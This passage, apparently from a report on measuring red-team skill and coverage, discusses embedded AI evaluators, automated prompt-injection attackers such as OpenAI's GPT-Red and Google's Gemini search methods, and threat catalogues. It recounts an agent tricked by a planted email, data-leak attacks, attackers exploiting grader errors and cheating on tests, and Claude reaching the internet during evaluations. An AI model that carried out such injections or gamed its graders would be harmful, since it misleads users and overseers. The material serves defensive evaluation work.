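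Krell's objection also matters for attack skill, because an embedded evaluator who reads reports and interviews staff for eleven months of the year has continuous access but hardly any practice at attacking. METR could avoid this by rotating its people between the embedded team and exercises like the ones it ran in March and October, if confidentiality rules allow it.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models among these resources.

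Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest pilot with published numbers. A team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls. If all six work full-time, that is about 520 working days, compared with 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit.

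| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Models' behaviour, including adversarial tests | Anthropic pays, and its parent company is a business partner |
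| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during a large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

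Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on the approved list. Von Arx argues that it is employees who tell investigators what the investigation is missing.

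OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for taking a voluntary step, but that it hasn't kept the promise of employee-like access.

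The pilots at OpenAI are long episodic engagements. A six-week visit is three times as long as a typical Pentagon exercise, and a four-month one is close in length to the six-month operation of 2023, but neither gives outsiders a permanent place in the company. If a different group comes each time, it will have to get to know the company from scratch. OpenAI's agreements allow at least Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which helps guard against presenting these engagements as permanent.

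Independent assessments depend on the companies' goodwill for now. Six large technology companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord in September that promises such assessments. An embedded evaluator can embarrass a developer with a critical report, which might delay a release. The published terms cover access and publication but leave the release decision with the developer.

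### Annual audits and "appropriate" access

Outsiders can examine a developer periodically instead of permanently. Annual audits of AI developers are due to begin in Illinois in 2028. Companies will have time to prepare because the date of such an audit is predictable, but auditors with several clients could stay in practice between visits. An auditor can also demand records of the whole year, including attacks that the company's red team tried and abandoned.

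A model could be released and go out of use between two yearly audits. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed sections of each, so a yearly audit would come half as often as the company's own reports. Audits would be a useful check on a red team's records, staffing and training, but they can't replace attacks on each new model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. A developer could plausibly call two days on site appropriate, while METR would want access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Bank testers in the EU work under much more detailed rules on who may attack and how often.

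The code's vagueness has one advantage, since a fixed list of access rights could go out of date as quickly as a fixed list of threats did at nuclear plants. But the code could require developers to publish how many days evaluators had, which versions they attacked and when each evaluator last carried out a similar attack. These requirements would go out of date more slowly, and companies could meet most of them without revealing trade secrets.

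### Anthropic's pause in cyber evaluations

Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations for several weeks in 2026, which might seem a good opportunity to observe skill decay. It stopped them on 23 July, the day it found signs in old test records that Claude had reached the internet during security evaluations. A week later it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, and blamed a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment.

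The company soon restarted its internal evaluations, but external evaluations of unreleased models stayed suspended for "several weeks", Reuters reported. They had resumed by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and had not restarted all of it by then.

Anthropic's account of the pause doesn't mention any effect on the testers' skill or suggest that anybody measured one. The pause lasted at most 39 days. People who did nothing relevant for that long would lose between 10 and 23 per cent of what they had gained in training, according to the three curves based on the laboratory studies. The real loss was probably smaller, because outside evaluators had other work and could keep testing models that were already public.

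These evaluations also differ from ordinary red-teaming because the model does most of the attacking. People build the target, tell the model what it may do and study the results. The skills they stopped practising were mainly designing and supervising tests, which the laboratory studies didn't cover.

Comparing results from before and after the pause wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic changed the rules. Partners must now try to find holes in the test environment before using it, make sure each task has a solution, and write explicit limits into every prompt. A monitor has to stop any run in which the model exceeds those limits. If Claude broke into fewer targets in September than in June, the new limits could be the reason, rather than a change in anyone's skill.

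An evaluator could still measure the effect of the next interruption with little effort. It could build two practice environments of equal difficulty, each with ten deliberate configuration mistakes, such as an open internet connection. Staff would search one before the break and the other on their first day back. This would test their ability to spot such mistakes, the skill that was missing when the outside partner left a connection open and nobody noticed for months.

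## Automated attackers and whether they keep attack skill

Developers also use AI models as automated attackers against their own models. The attacker writes an attack, the target responds, and a grader (another model or a simple program) scores the result. The attacker then uses the score to improve its next attempt.

A developer can store each successful attack in a library and rerun it on later models. This preserves the attacks but doesn't improve them. The developer can instead use the attacks' scores to retrain the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A trained attacker can improve a great deal, but learning a new attack may make it worse at an old one.

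A trained automated attacker, unlike a person, doesn't lose skill through disuse. If a company switches one off for a year and then runs it on the same target, it will do as well as before. Only further training can reduce its skill, and the company can guard against that by saving a copy first. The larger risks are that its attacks become obsolete or that it keeps repeating the same few.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

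OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained to hijack the AI agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. It can revise the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

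In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for other fixes, such as changes to its monitoring. By December 2025, one such round had produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users.

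OpenAI says the automated attacker produced strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. But OpenAI gives no success rates and doesn't say how many of the human testers' attacks the attacker missed.

### Old attacks on a new Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes several automated attack methods that Google tested on its Gemini models. Google used them to try to make Gemini send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an outsider. In the actor-critic method, one model proposes attacks and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. TAP branches out from promising attacks and drops weak ones. All three start a new search for each target, so they store little attack skill that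 could decay.

Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70 per cent of test conversations in every scenario. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. To test it, the researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0, but only 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the search methods on Gemini 2.5 itself.

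| Search method | Email task, Gemini 2.0 | Email task, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 was harder to attack, but by much less than the replay had suggested. The replayed prompts covered a different mix of tasks, so the 18 per cent isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. Even so, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only the replay.

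Part of the problem is that Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from the same search methods, though with different tools. The more a developer trains a model on its library of attacks, the less the developer can learn about the model from those attacks. A developer should therefore keep some attacks, including whole types of attack, out of training.

A library is still useful for regression tests, in which a developer reruns old attacks after each change to check that past repairs still work. Old attacks can also work better than new ones. The Google researchers compared both against eight defences for Gemini 2.0, using all three methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and method, attacks developed on the undefended model did better than attacks adapted to the defence. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search misleading feedback without making the model much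 safer.

### GPT-Red and the test for forgetting

GPT-Red, OpenAI's successor to the Atlas work, is an automated attacker built from GPT-5.5. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, say that training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red earns a reward for each valid attack, while the defenders training alongside it earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

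The researchers also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at skills such as following instructions. This is a form of rehearsal, like the practice people use to keep their skills.

Researchers tested directly for forgetting in a controlled experiment. They saved copies of an attacker and a defender at several points in training, then ran each saved attacker against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the early defenders, whereas forgetting would have made them do worse.

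This is good evidence that the attacker kept its overall ability, but not that it kept every technique. A later attacker could beat every early defender with one powerful new attack, even if it could no longer produce the simpler ones. To check, the researchers could ask each saved attacker to produce a working example of each older type of attack.

When only the attacker was learning, it did well against the model it trained on but worse against others. In early trials with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In a run against nine of them, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to adjust to its target.

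GPT-Red's attacks are also less effective on newer models. When OpenAI replayed a set of them on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. None of the human-written attacks from the successor to Gray Swan's 2025 competition worked on that model, and new attacks by GPT-Red in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Both results suggest a large improvement, but GPT-Red was testing a model it had helped to train, and a separately trained attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red had never exploited.

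### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained an attacker whose best version succeeded on about 90 per cent of harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When they trained attackers and defenders together, they found a similar loss of variety, with the attackers increasingly relying on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies that encourage more varied word choice. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the most common strategy unchanged.

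The narrow attacks may also have left gaps in the defender's training. Training with the stronger attacker cut the attack success rate from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent on one standard set, but only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent on a collection of jailbreaks in a different style.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety attackers lost in three training runs with small open models. A program that compares the meaning of texts measured how much the attacks for the same goal differed from one another. After 24 updates, the attackers had lost 37 to 39 per cent of their original variety, while their success rate on the first try had risen from 4 per cent or less to between 58 and 85 per cent.

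The attacks had also grown longer, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. Adjusting for length reduced the estimated loss to between 28 and 32 per cent. Tava decided when to stop the study after seeing interim results, which may exaggerate the loss somewhat.

An automated attacker can lose variety without forgetting how to carry out any type of attack. Tava reports the share of successful attacks belonging to each type, which we can convert to approximate counts. The early and late periods each cover 13,824 attempts.

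| Type of attack | Early successes | Late successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction or a hypothetical case | 78 (14%) | 3,549 (63%) |
| Change of format, such as a translation | 288 (53%) | 882 (16%) |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 91 (17%) | 432 (8%) |
| Innocent-looking background story | 56 (10%) | 623 (11%) |
| Role play | 21 (4%) | 124 (2%) |
| Disguised wording | 3 (1%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Claims of authority | 4 (1%) | Almost none |

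Format changes fell from over half of successful attacks to less than a sixth, but the number of successful format changes tripled. The attackers seem to have kept most of their old methods and improved at them, while improving much faster at one new method. Only claims of authority may have disappeared, but there were too few at the start to be sure. A program labeled the attacks by type and nobody checked the labels by hand, so the counts are rough.

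Tava (2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, by comparing an attacker whose defender kept learning with one whose defender never changed. After 12 updates, the first attacker had kept 89 per cent of its variety and the second only 50 per cent. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled earlier failures. An attacker rewarded only for success will therefore tend to copy what has already worked.

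Each condition had only one run, so part of the gap could be luck. In the earlier study, all three attackers fell below 75 per cent at some point in their first 12 updates, even though they also faced defenders that kept learning. Still, a changing target would plausibly delay the narrowing.

Developers could reward an attacker for finding something new as well as for succeeding. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for AI agents, similarly distinguishes how often an attacker succeeds from how many different techniques it can make work. Most automated attackers aim only for success. OpenAI says GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse, but it bases this on researchers' inspection of examples and gives no measurement like Tava's.

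### Automated and human attackers on the same tasks

Whether people or automated attackers do better depends on the type of automated attacker. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, a crowd of people beat an automated search, but the search didn't use an attacker trained like GPT-Red.

OpenAI later compared GPT-Red with human attackers, using scenarios from the competition that supplied the human-written attacks for its GPT-5.6 test. It removed the human attacks and had AI models write new ones against the older GPT-5.1. With a single untested attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers. It did much better when it could try out drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

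This is the best available evidence that an automated attacker can outperform people at prompt injection. But it comes from the developer of both the attacker and the target, and the measure was the average success of an attack. A crowd that made thousands of poor attempts and had one brilliant idea would score low on that measure. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

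A better comparison would give human testers and the automated attacker the same access and budget, then count the distinct weaknesses each found. Suppose the human testers find 40 weaknesses and the automated attacker finds 100, including 30 of the same ones. A company that dismissed its human testers because the automated attacker found more would miss ten weaknesses, and those ten might be the most serious.

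### How much human practice still matters

Capable automated attackers weaken the case for keeping people in constant practice at writing attacks. These systems can run every night and aren't subject to staff turnover. OpenAI expects its automated attackers to improve as their underlying models improve. A human team that needs three days to relearn its skills can't match such systems on routine attacks.

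Automated attackers can also handle some unfamiliar tasks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training improved an attacker even on goals it hadn't encountered before. GPT-Red attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

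However, OpenAI's staff chose those three goals, described the system to GPT-Red and gave it a simulation to practise on. They had to recognise that cancelling a stranger's order was worth testing. The general-purpose attacker also needs a grader for each new goal, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as harm.

Graders make mistakes, and training can teach an attacker to exploit them. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target was told not to use emoji or similar symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check would wrongly count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. They can also cheat by changing parts of a test that a real attacker couldn't reach, so the company uses programs and other models to reject invalid attacks. People still checked some results, and they found that the only apparent success of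 the old human attacks on GPT-5.6 was a grading error.

People are also needed to notice kinds of failure that the automated loop doesn't yet test for. Google's researchers found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand and automated the work later, because manual testing couldn't keep up with new models. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks hidden in images, and British government experts still jailbroke GPT-5.6 before its release. This doesn't contradict GPT-Red's results, which concern a different danger, but it shows why a company shouldn't rely on one automated attacker.

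A company can probably already use automated attackers for most prompt injection testing in familiar settings. Its human testers would then spend more time choosing goals, checking graders and exploring unfamiliar systems, which would still require some attack skill. GPT-Red responds well to examples and general advice about strategy, and an experienced attacker is likely to give better advice than someone who has only read the reports.

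### Whether automation weakens human testers

The company studies of automated attackers don't test whether people who rely on these tools become worse at attacking without them. That worry comes mainly from an analogy with the laboratory studies, in which people lost skill without practice. Most of those skills were physical, so someone who writes attacks on AI models may forget at quite a different rate.

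General Motors' mechanics may have forgotten how to repair faults they rarely saw. Human testers may lose skill in the same way if automated attackers find all the common weaknesses and leave them only an occasional difficult one. Unlike the mechanics, though, the testers have a machine that produces new examples to study.

Automation could also make testers better by showing them hundreds of successful attacks they would never have invented. The effect probably depends on whether they study the attacks or just pass the results along.

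A company could run a randomised trial to find out whether relying on an automated attacker weakens its testers' skills. For six months, half of the testers would use the automated attacker for all their work, while the other half would attack by hand one day a week. Both groups would then attack an unfamiliar system, first unaided and then with the automated attacker. If the first group did worse unaided but equally well with the tool, the company could accept some loss of skill, provided it kept a few people in practice at finding the weaknesses the tool misses. If that group also did worse with the tool, the weekly day of manual work would be worthwhile.

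## Measuring coverage against real threats

The denominator of a red team's coverage percentage is a list of threats. The list should name the likely adversaries, what each of them wants and which techniques they could use to get it. It should also give each technique a weight, because some attacks would do far more harm than others, and include a date, because adversaries and systems change.

Suppose a company's list has ten techniques and its red team has tested eight. By simple count, coverage is 80 per cent. But if the two untested techniques carry half of the total threat weight, weighted coverage is 50 per cent. The team may also have reproduced the eight it tested imperfectly. A fidelity score for each test can account for this, on a scale from 0 for no resemblance to the real attack to 1 for everything the real adversary would do. At an average fidelity of 0.6, coverage is 0.5 × 0.6,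 or 30 per cent.

For a longer list, multiply each technique's weight by the fidelity of its test, counting anything untested as zero. Then add up the results and divide by the total weight.

All three percentages are worth publishing because the drops between them point to different problems, although none of the three measures the chance of stopping an attack. The drop from 80 to 50 per cent shows that the team skipped important techniques, and the drop from 50 to 30 per cent shows how loosely it imitated the rest.

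### Who sets the weights

A sensible weight multiplies how often an attack is likely to happen by how much damage it would do. Suppose a company expects 100 password thefts a year at £10,000 each, and puts the chance of a £100 million sabotage attack at 1 per cent a year. Each threat costs it an average of £1 million a year, so the two should get the same weight, whereas a count of incidents would give sabotage almost none.

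Public data mostly measure how often attackers use each technique. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer networks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense collects sightings of these techniques, and its *Key Results* reports that 15 of them made up 82 per cent of sightings between August 2021 and September 2023. ATT&CK listed 191 techniques for company networks in 2022, so a team that tested only those 15 would have covered 8 per cent of the list but 82 per cent of the sightings.

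Sightings also depend on where people look. Most of the center's sightings came from Windows computers and from attackers with only an ordinary user's privileges. The security company Red Canary says that when an unexpected technique enters its top 30, it is almost always because the company's own analysts have turned to a new area, such as cloud services. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of the techniques appeared in none of them. Some may be rare, but others may just be hard to see, so giving each a small minimum weight would be safer than giving it none.

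The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* describes the center's method for ranking techniques by how common they are, whether many attacks have to pass through them, and how much defenders can do about them. The last criterion helps a defender decide what to fix first, but in a coverage score it would give less weight to the attacks that nobody knows how to stop.

Weights also go out of date. Microsoft says the ranking's frequency data came from 1.1 million encounters between April 2019 and July 2021. Anyone who still uses those figures is preparing for attacks more than five years old.

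Whoever sets the weights can remove a threat from the test by giving it a weight of zero. The nuclear industry's complaints helped to get weapons left out of the design basis threat, and a product group that wants to launch on time has a similar interest in a short list of threats. The people who set the weights should therefore be independent of both the product group and the red team, and they should finish before testing begins.

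Even honest experts will disagree about weights, so it helps to show how much the result depends on the weights chosen. In the ten-technique example, coverage after the fidelity adjustment is 48 per cent if the two untested techniques get a fifth of the total weight, and 18 per cent if they get seven-tenths. If the experts can't narrow that range, a single figure of 30 per cent is too precise.

### Judging fidelity and discounting old results

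A red team knows best what it did, but it has reason to score itself generously. Analysts who follow the real adversary could instead take a sample of tests from the team's logs and score how closely they match that adversary. Aggressor certification has a similar purpose, but it tests what pilots know about the threat rather than what they did.

An average score can hide a serious gap in a test. Suppose a team imitates a patient foreign intelligence service and scores 0.9 for its tools, 0.9 for its methods and 0 for persistence, because it had only three days. The average is 0.6, even though the team never tested whether the defenders would notice an intruder who waits for months. When an attack can't work without one of its parts, the lowest score is a better guide than the average.

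Old results should count for less, but a fixed expiry date is a crude way to discount them because systems change at different rates. Some banking systems hardly change in a year, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. An organisation could instead repeat a random sample of last year's tests on the current system. Suppose it has 30 per cent coverage, with 10 points from this year's tests and 20 from last year's. If 15 of 20 repeated tests give the same result, last year's tests count for three-quarters of their original value, or 15 points, and total coverage falls to 25 per cent.

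Replaying old attacks measures changes in the system but not in its adversaries. When Google replayed old attacks on Gemini 2.5, the model looked much safer than it did against new ones. Someone still has to revise the threat list, and any technique added to it starts with zero coverage.

### Why a filled-in matrix can mislead

ATT&CK sorts what attackers do into tactics (goals such as stealing passwords or moving to another computer) and techniques (ways of achieving those goals). MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Security teams often lay these out as a grid and colour in each technique they have tested or can detect.

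The grid provides a common vocabulary and quickly shows where nobody has looked. But a coloured square shows little about which variants of a technique the defenders can detect. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Antonia Feffer (2026) gives the example of an intruder who creates a scheduled task, a program that Windows runs automatically at a set time. The intruder can use a typed command, a PowerShell script, a task file or a direct change to the Windows registry. If a technique has eight known variants and the defenders can detect two, Feffer would report 2/8 rather than colour the square green.

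Red teams should count the same way. A team that creates one scheduled task with a typed command has tested one variant, and the defenders may miss the other seven. The same is true of attacks on AI models. *AutoPI* cites a test in which recasting a single attempt to leak data raised its success rate on GPT-4o from zero to as much as 100 per cent.

The grid also changes. A team that tested 100 of the 191 techniques in the 2022 list had 52 per cent coverage, but the same work would cover 44 per cent of the 227 in the October 2026 list. In April 2026 MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. An old grid therefore has to be mapped to the new one before the two can be compared.

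Total coverage figures can hide large differences between the stages of an attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that ATT&CK offered detection guidance for 294 of 333 techniques relevant to healthcare, or 88 per cent. But the guidance gave an average of five data sources for each technique used to steal data from a network, and only 0.67 for each one used to scout the target beforehand, so defenders have little help in spotting an attack early.

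The catalogue also can't contain attacks that nobody has seen yet. MITRE includes only behaviour it has repeatedly verified. In its guidelines, MITRE warns users not to declare success when they have covered a technique.

### What security products claim to detect

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined the detection rules of three commercial products that monitor company computers for signs of intrusion. Each rule describes suspicious behaviour and is labelled with the ATT&CK techniques it is supposed to detect. In October 2022, the labels covered 55 per cent of the techniques for Carbon Black, 52 per cent for Splunk and 48 per cent for Elastic.

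Many of the rules were ones that analysts would probably ignore on a busy day. When the researchers counted only the rules that the vendors had scored as high risk, Splunk's coverage fell to 25 per cent and Elastic's to 26 per cent. (Carbon Black didn't publish risk scores.)

None of the products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. The researchers judged that the known ways of detecting 21 of these didn't work well. Thirteen of the 53 targeted systems other than the computers these products monitor. A product with 100 per cent coverage would therefore probably contain a lot of bad rules.

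The products also labelled the same threats differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products named. For 19 of them, no two products shared a single technique label. Some of this difference is natural, since a criminal group does many things and each vendor may have written a rule for a different one. But Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way to control a hijacked computer, and Splunk as a way to steal data.

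Two red teams could carry out the same attack but mark it as different techniques on their coverage grids. A company that combined the grids would count that one attack as two techniques.

This study compared labels and scores, so it can't show how many real attacks the products would catch. It does show that a claimed coverage percentage is poor evidence of detection, yet a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its clients took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure".

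Later work suggests the labels are still unreliable. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined 3,110 rules in Sigma, a large public collection, and reports that nobody checks the labels against what a rule matches. About 11 per cent of the rules named a tactic but no technique, and another 34 per cent named only a broad technique where narrower sub-techniques existed.

The center addresses this with a calculator that analyses each rule to identify which variants of a technique it could detect. It also scores how easily an attacker could avoid the rule and how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. This is much better than counting labels, but it only analyses the rules as written. To find out whether a rule works in practice, an organisation has to ask its red team to trigger it.

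### Catalogues of attacks on AI

ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI systems. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. Any coverage figure based on ATLAS therefore needs to give the month of the version used.

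Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS includes techniques that nobody has used in a real attack. MITRE rates the evidence for each technique, and "feasible" means only that it has worked in research. An organisation could use these ratings to help weight techniques, although an attack can move quickly from the laboratory to real use.

The choice of denominator can change measured coverage greatly. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks in 932 papers on language models into 507 types and arranged the types in a grid of 24 cells by the attacker's goal and the defence the attack gets around. Three widely used test suites, including AgentDojo, together covered at most six cells, or 25 per cent.

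But those six cells contain 409 of the 507 types, so weighting each cell by its number of types gives about 81 per cent. Even that overstates coverage, because a suite can touch a cell without testing every type in it. One suite, HarmBench, uses 18 attack methods in four cells that hold 364 types.

Weighting by the number of types is also questionable, because researchers have written far more about getting models to produce forbidden text than about overloading them. Forbidden text therefore accounts for 74 per cent of the types. None of the three suites tests attacks that disrupt a service, although one such published attack made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal. Iyer and colleagues' grid also has a gap, since one of the six covered cells contains no attack types even though two of the suites test it.

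Full coverage is easy to reach when the list of threat categories is very coarse. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated attacker partly by how many of six threat categories it triggers, so six findings, one in each category, would earn a perfect score on that measure. The paper sensibly reports five other measures, including how severe the findings are and whether the attacks work when repeated.

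*AutoPI* measures the share of techniques with at least one success. This is a good way to compare attackers on the same target, but the score depends on the strength of the defence as well as on coverage. If a team tries all ten techniques on its list properly and the system resists nine, the score would be 10 per cent, even though the team has tested all ten.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

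All of these measures depend on a list that someone has compiled. Capture-recapture instead estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose two red teams independently attack the same system. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 of the flaws are found by both. The second team therefore found 30 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 30 per cent of all the flaws in the system, the total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together the teams found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 to find.

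With so few flaws in common, the estimate is rough. A standard formula gives a plausible range of about 65 to 130.

The method also scores each team by the share of the other team's flaws that it found. If the first team is the company's standing team and the second is a visiting one, the standing team found 12 of the 30 flaws the visitors found, or 40 per cent. A company that already pays for both kinds of team could calculate this at little extra cost.

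The estimate is too low if the two teams think alike. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, but both teams' training prepares them to find only 50. The first team finds 80 per cent of those 50, which is 40, and the second finds 60 per cent, which is 30. On average they will have 24 in common, so together they will have found 46. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50, which leaves out the flaws their training did not prepare them to find. Coverage therefore appears to be 92 per cent when it is actually 46 per cent.

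Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one team searches mainly the website and the other mainly the office network, they might find only four of the same flaws. The estimated total would rise to 300, and the company would worry about flaws that don't exist.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs to make it crash. The searches aren't independent, and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Human teams have the second problem too. If the company fails to recognise that four of the 12 shared flaws are shared because the teams described them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. This is a serious danger for AI, since Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 different names.

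The system also has to stay the same for both searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a code-review team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, to see whether a second team finds them too. A company should not leave dangerous flaws in a live system for this purpose, but it could keep an unrepaired copy for the second team.

To get a useful estimate, an organisation should pick teams with different training and keep them from reading each other's reports until both have finished. Even then, it should treat the total as a minimum, because there may be flaws that neither team can find.

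### Estimating what more testing would find

The Good-Turing estimate, which needs only one team, approximates the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind that hasn't appeared before. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

Suppose a red team has made 200 successful attacks and sorted them into types, and 14 of those attacks are the only example of their type. The estimate is that about 14/200, or 7 per cent, of further successes should be of new types. If one of the 200 is set aside at random, the chance that the other 199 include nothing of its type is exactly 14 in 200, so another success from the same source has roughly that chance of being of a new type.

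At that rate, the team can expect its next new type after about 14 more successes. A manager could use this estimate to decide when to stop. If each success takes a day of work and a new type is worth three weeks of the team's time, it is still worth carrying on.

The remaining 93 per cent is the share of future successes that would be of known types, not the share of all types that the team has found. The other 7 per cent could be spread across 700 unknown types, each accounting for one in 10,000 successes.

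It also applies only to the same attackers searching in the same way. A criminal with different habits might use one of those 700 types every time. Even the same team breaks the assumption if it learns a new method, as a good team should.

*STADS* (2018), by Böhme, applies the idea to software testing. It treats fuzzing as a search for species, where each input is an animal and each path through the program is a species. After 100 hours of one test, the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about two in 100 million, so a tester could expect to run about 50 million more inputs before finding one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the method to predict how much risk would remain after a given amount of further testing.

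A fuzzer suits this method because it can run millions of inputs under fixed rules, but *STADS* found that the estimated chance could still change by orders of magnitude within seconds. Estimates from a few hundred human attacks are likely to be rough too.

No one seems to have published an estimate of how often further AI red-teaming would find new types of attack, although the data would be easy to collect. The organisers of the Gray Swan competitions have thousands of successful attacks, which they could sort by type to estimate how often the same participants would find a new type against each model in another month.

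The estimate would depend heavily on how finely they divided the successes into types. Tava sorted an automated attacker's successes into only seven types, and early in training even the rarest had about three successes. Because no type was seen exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which would wrongly suggest that nothing was left to discover. If every small change in wording counted as a new type, the estimate would be close to 100 per cent.

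### Planting weaknesses to test the testers

An organisation can measure a red team's detection rate by planting weaknesses in a system and counting how many the team finds. The ideal comparison of standing and episodic teams uses the same method, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions it.

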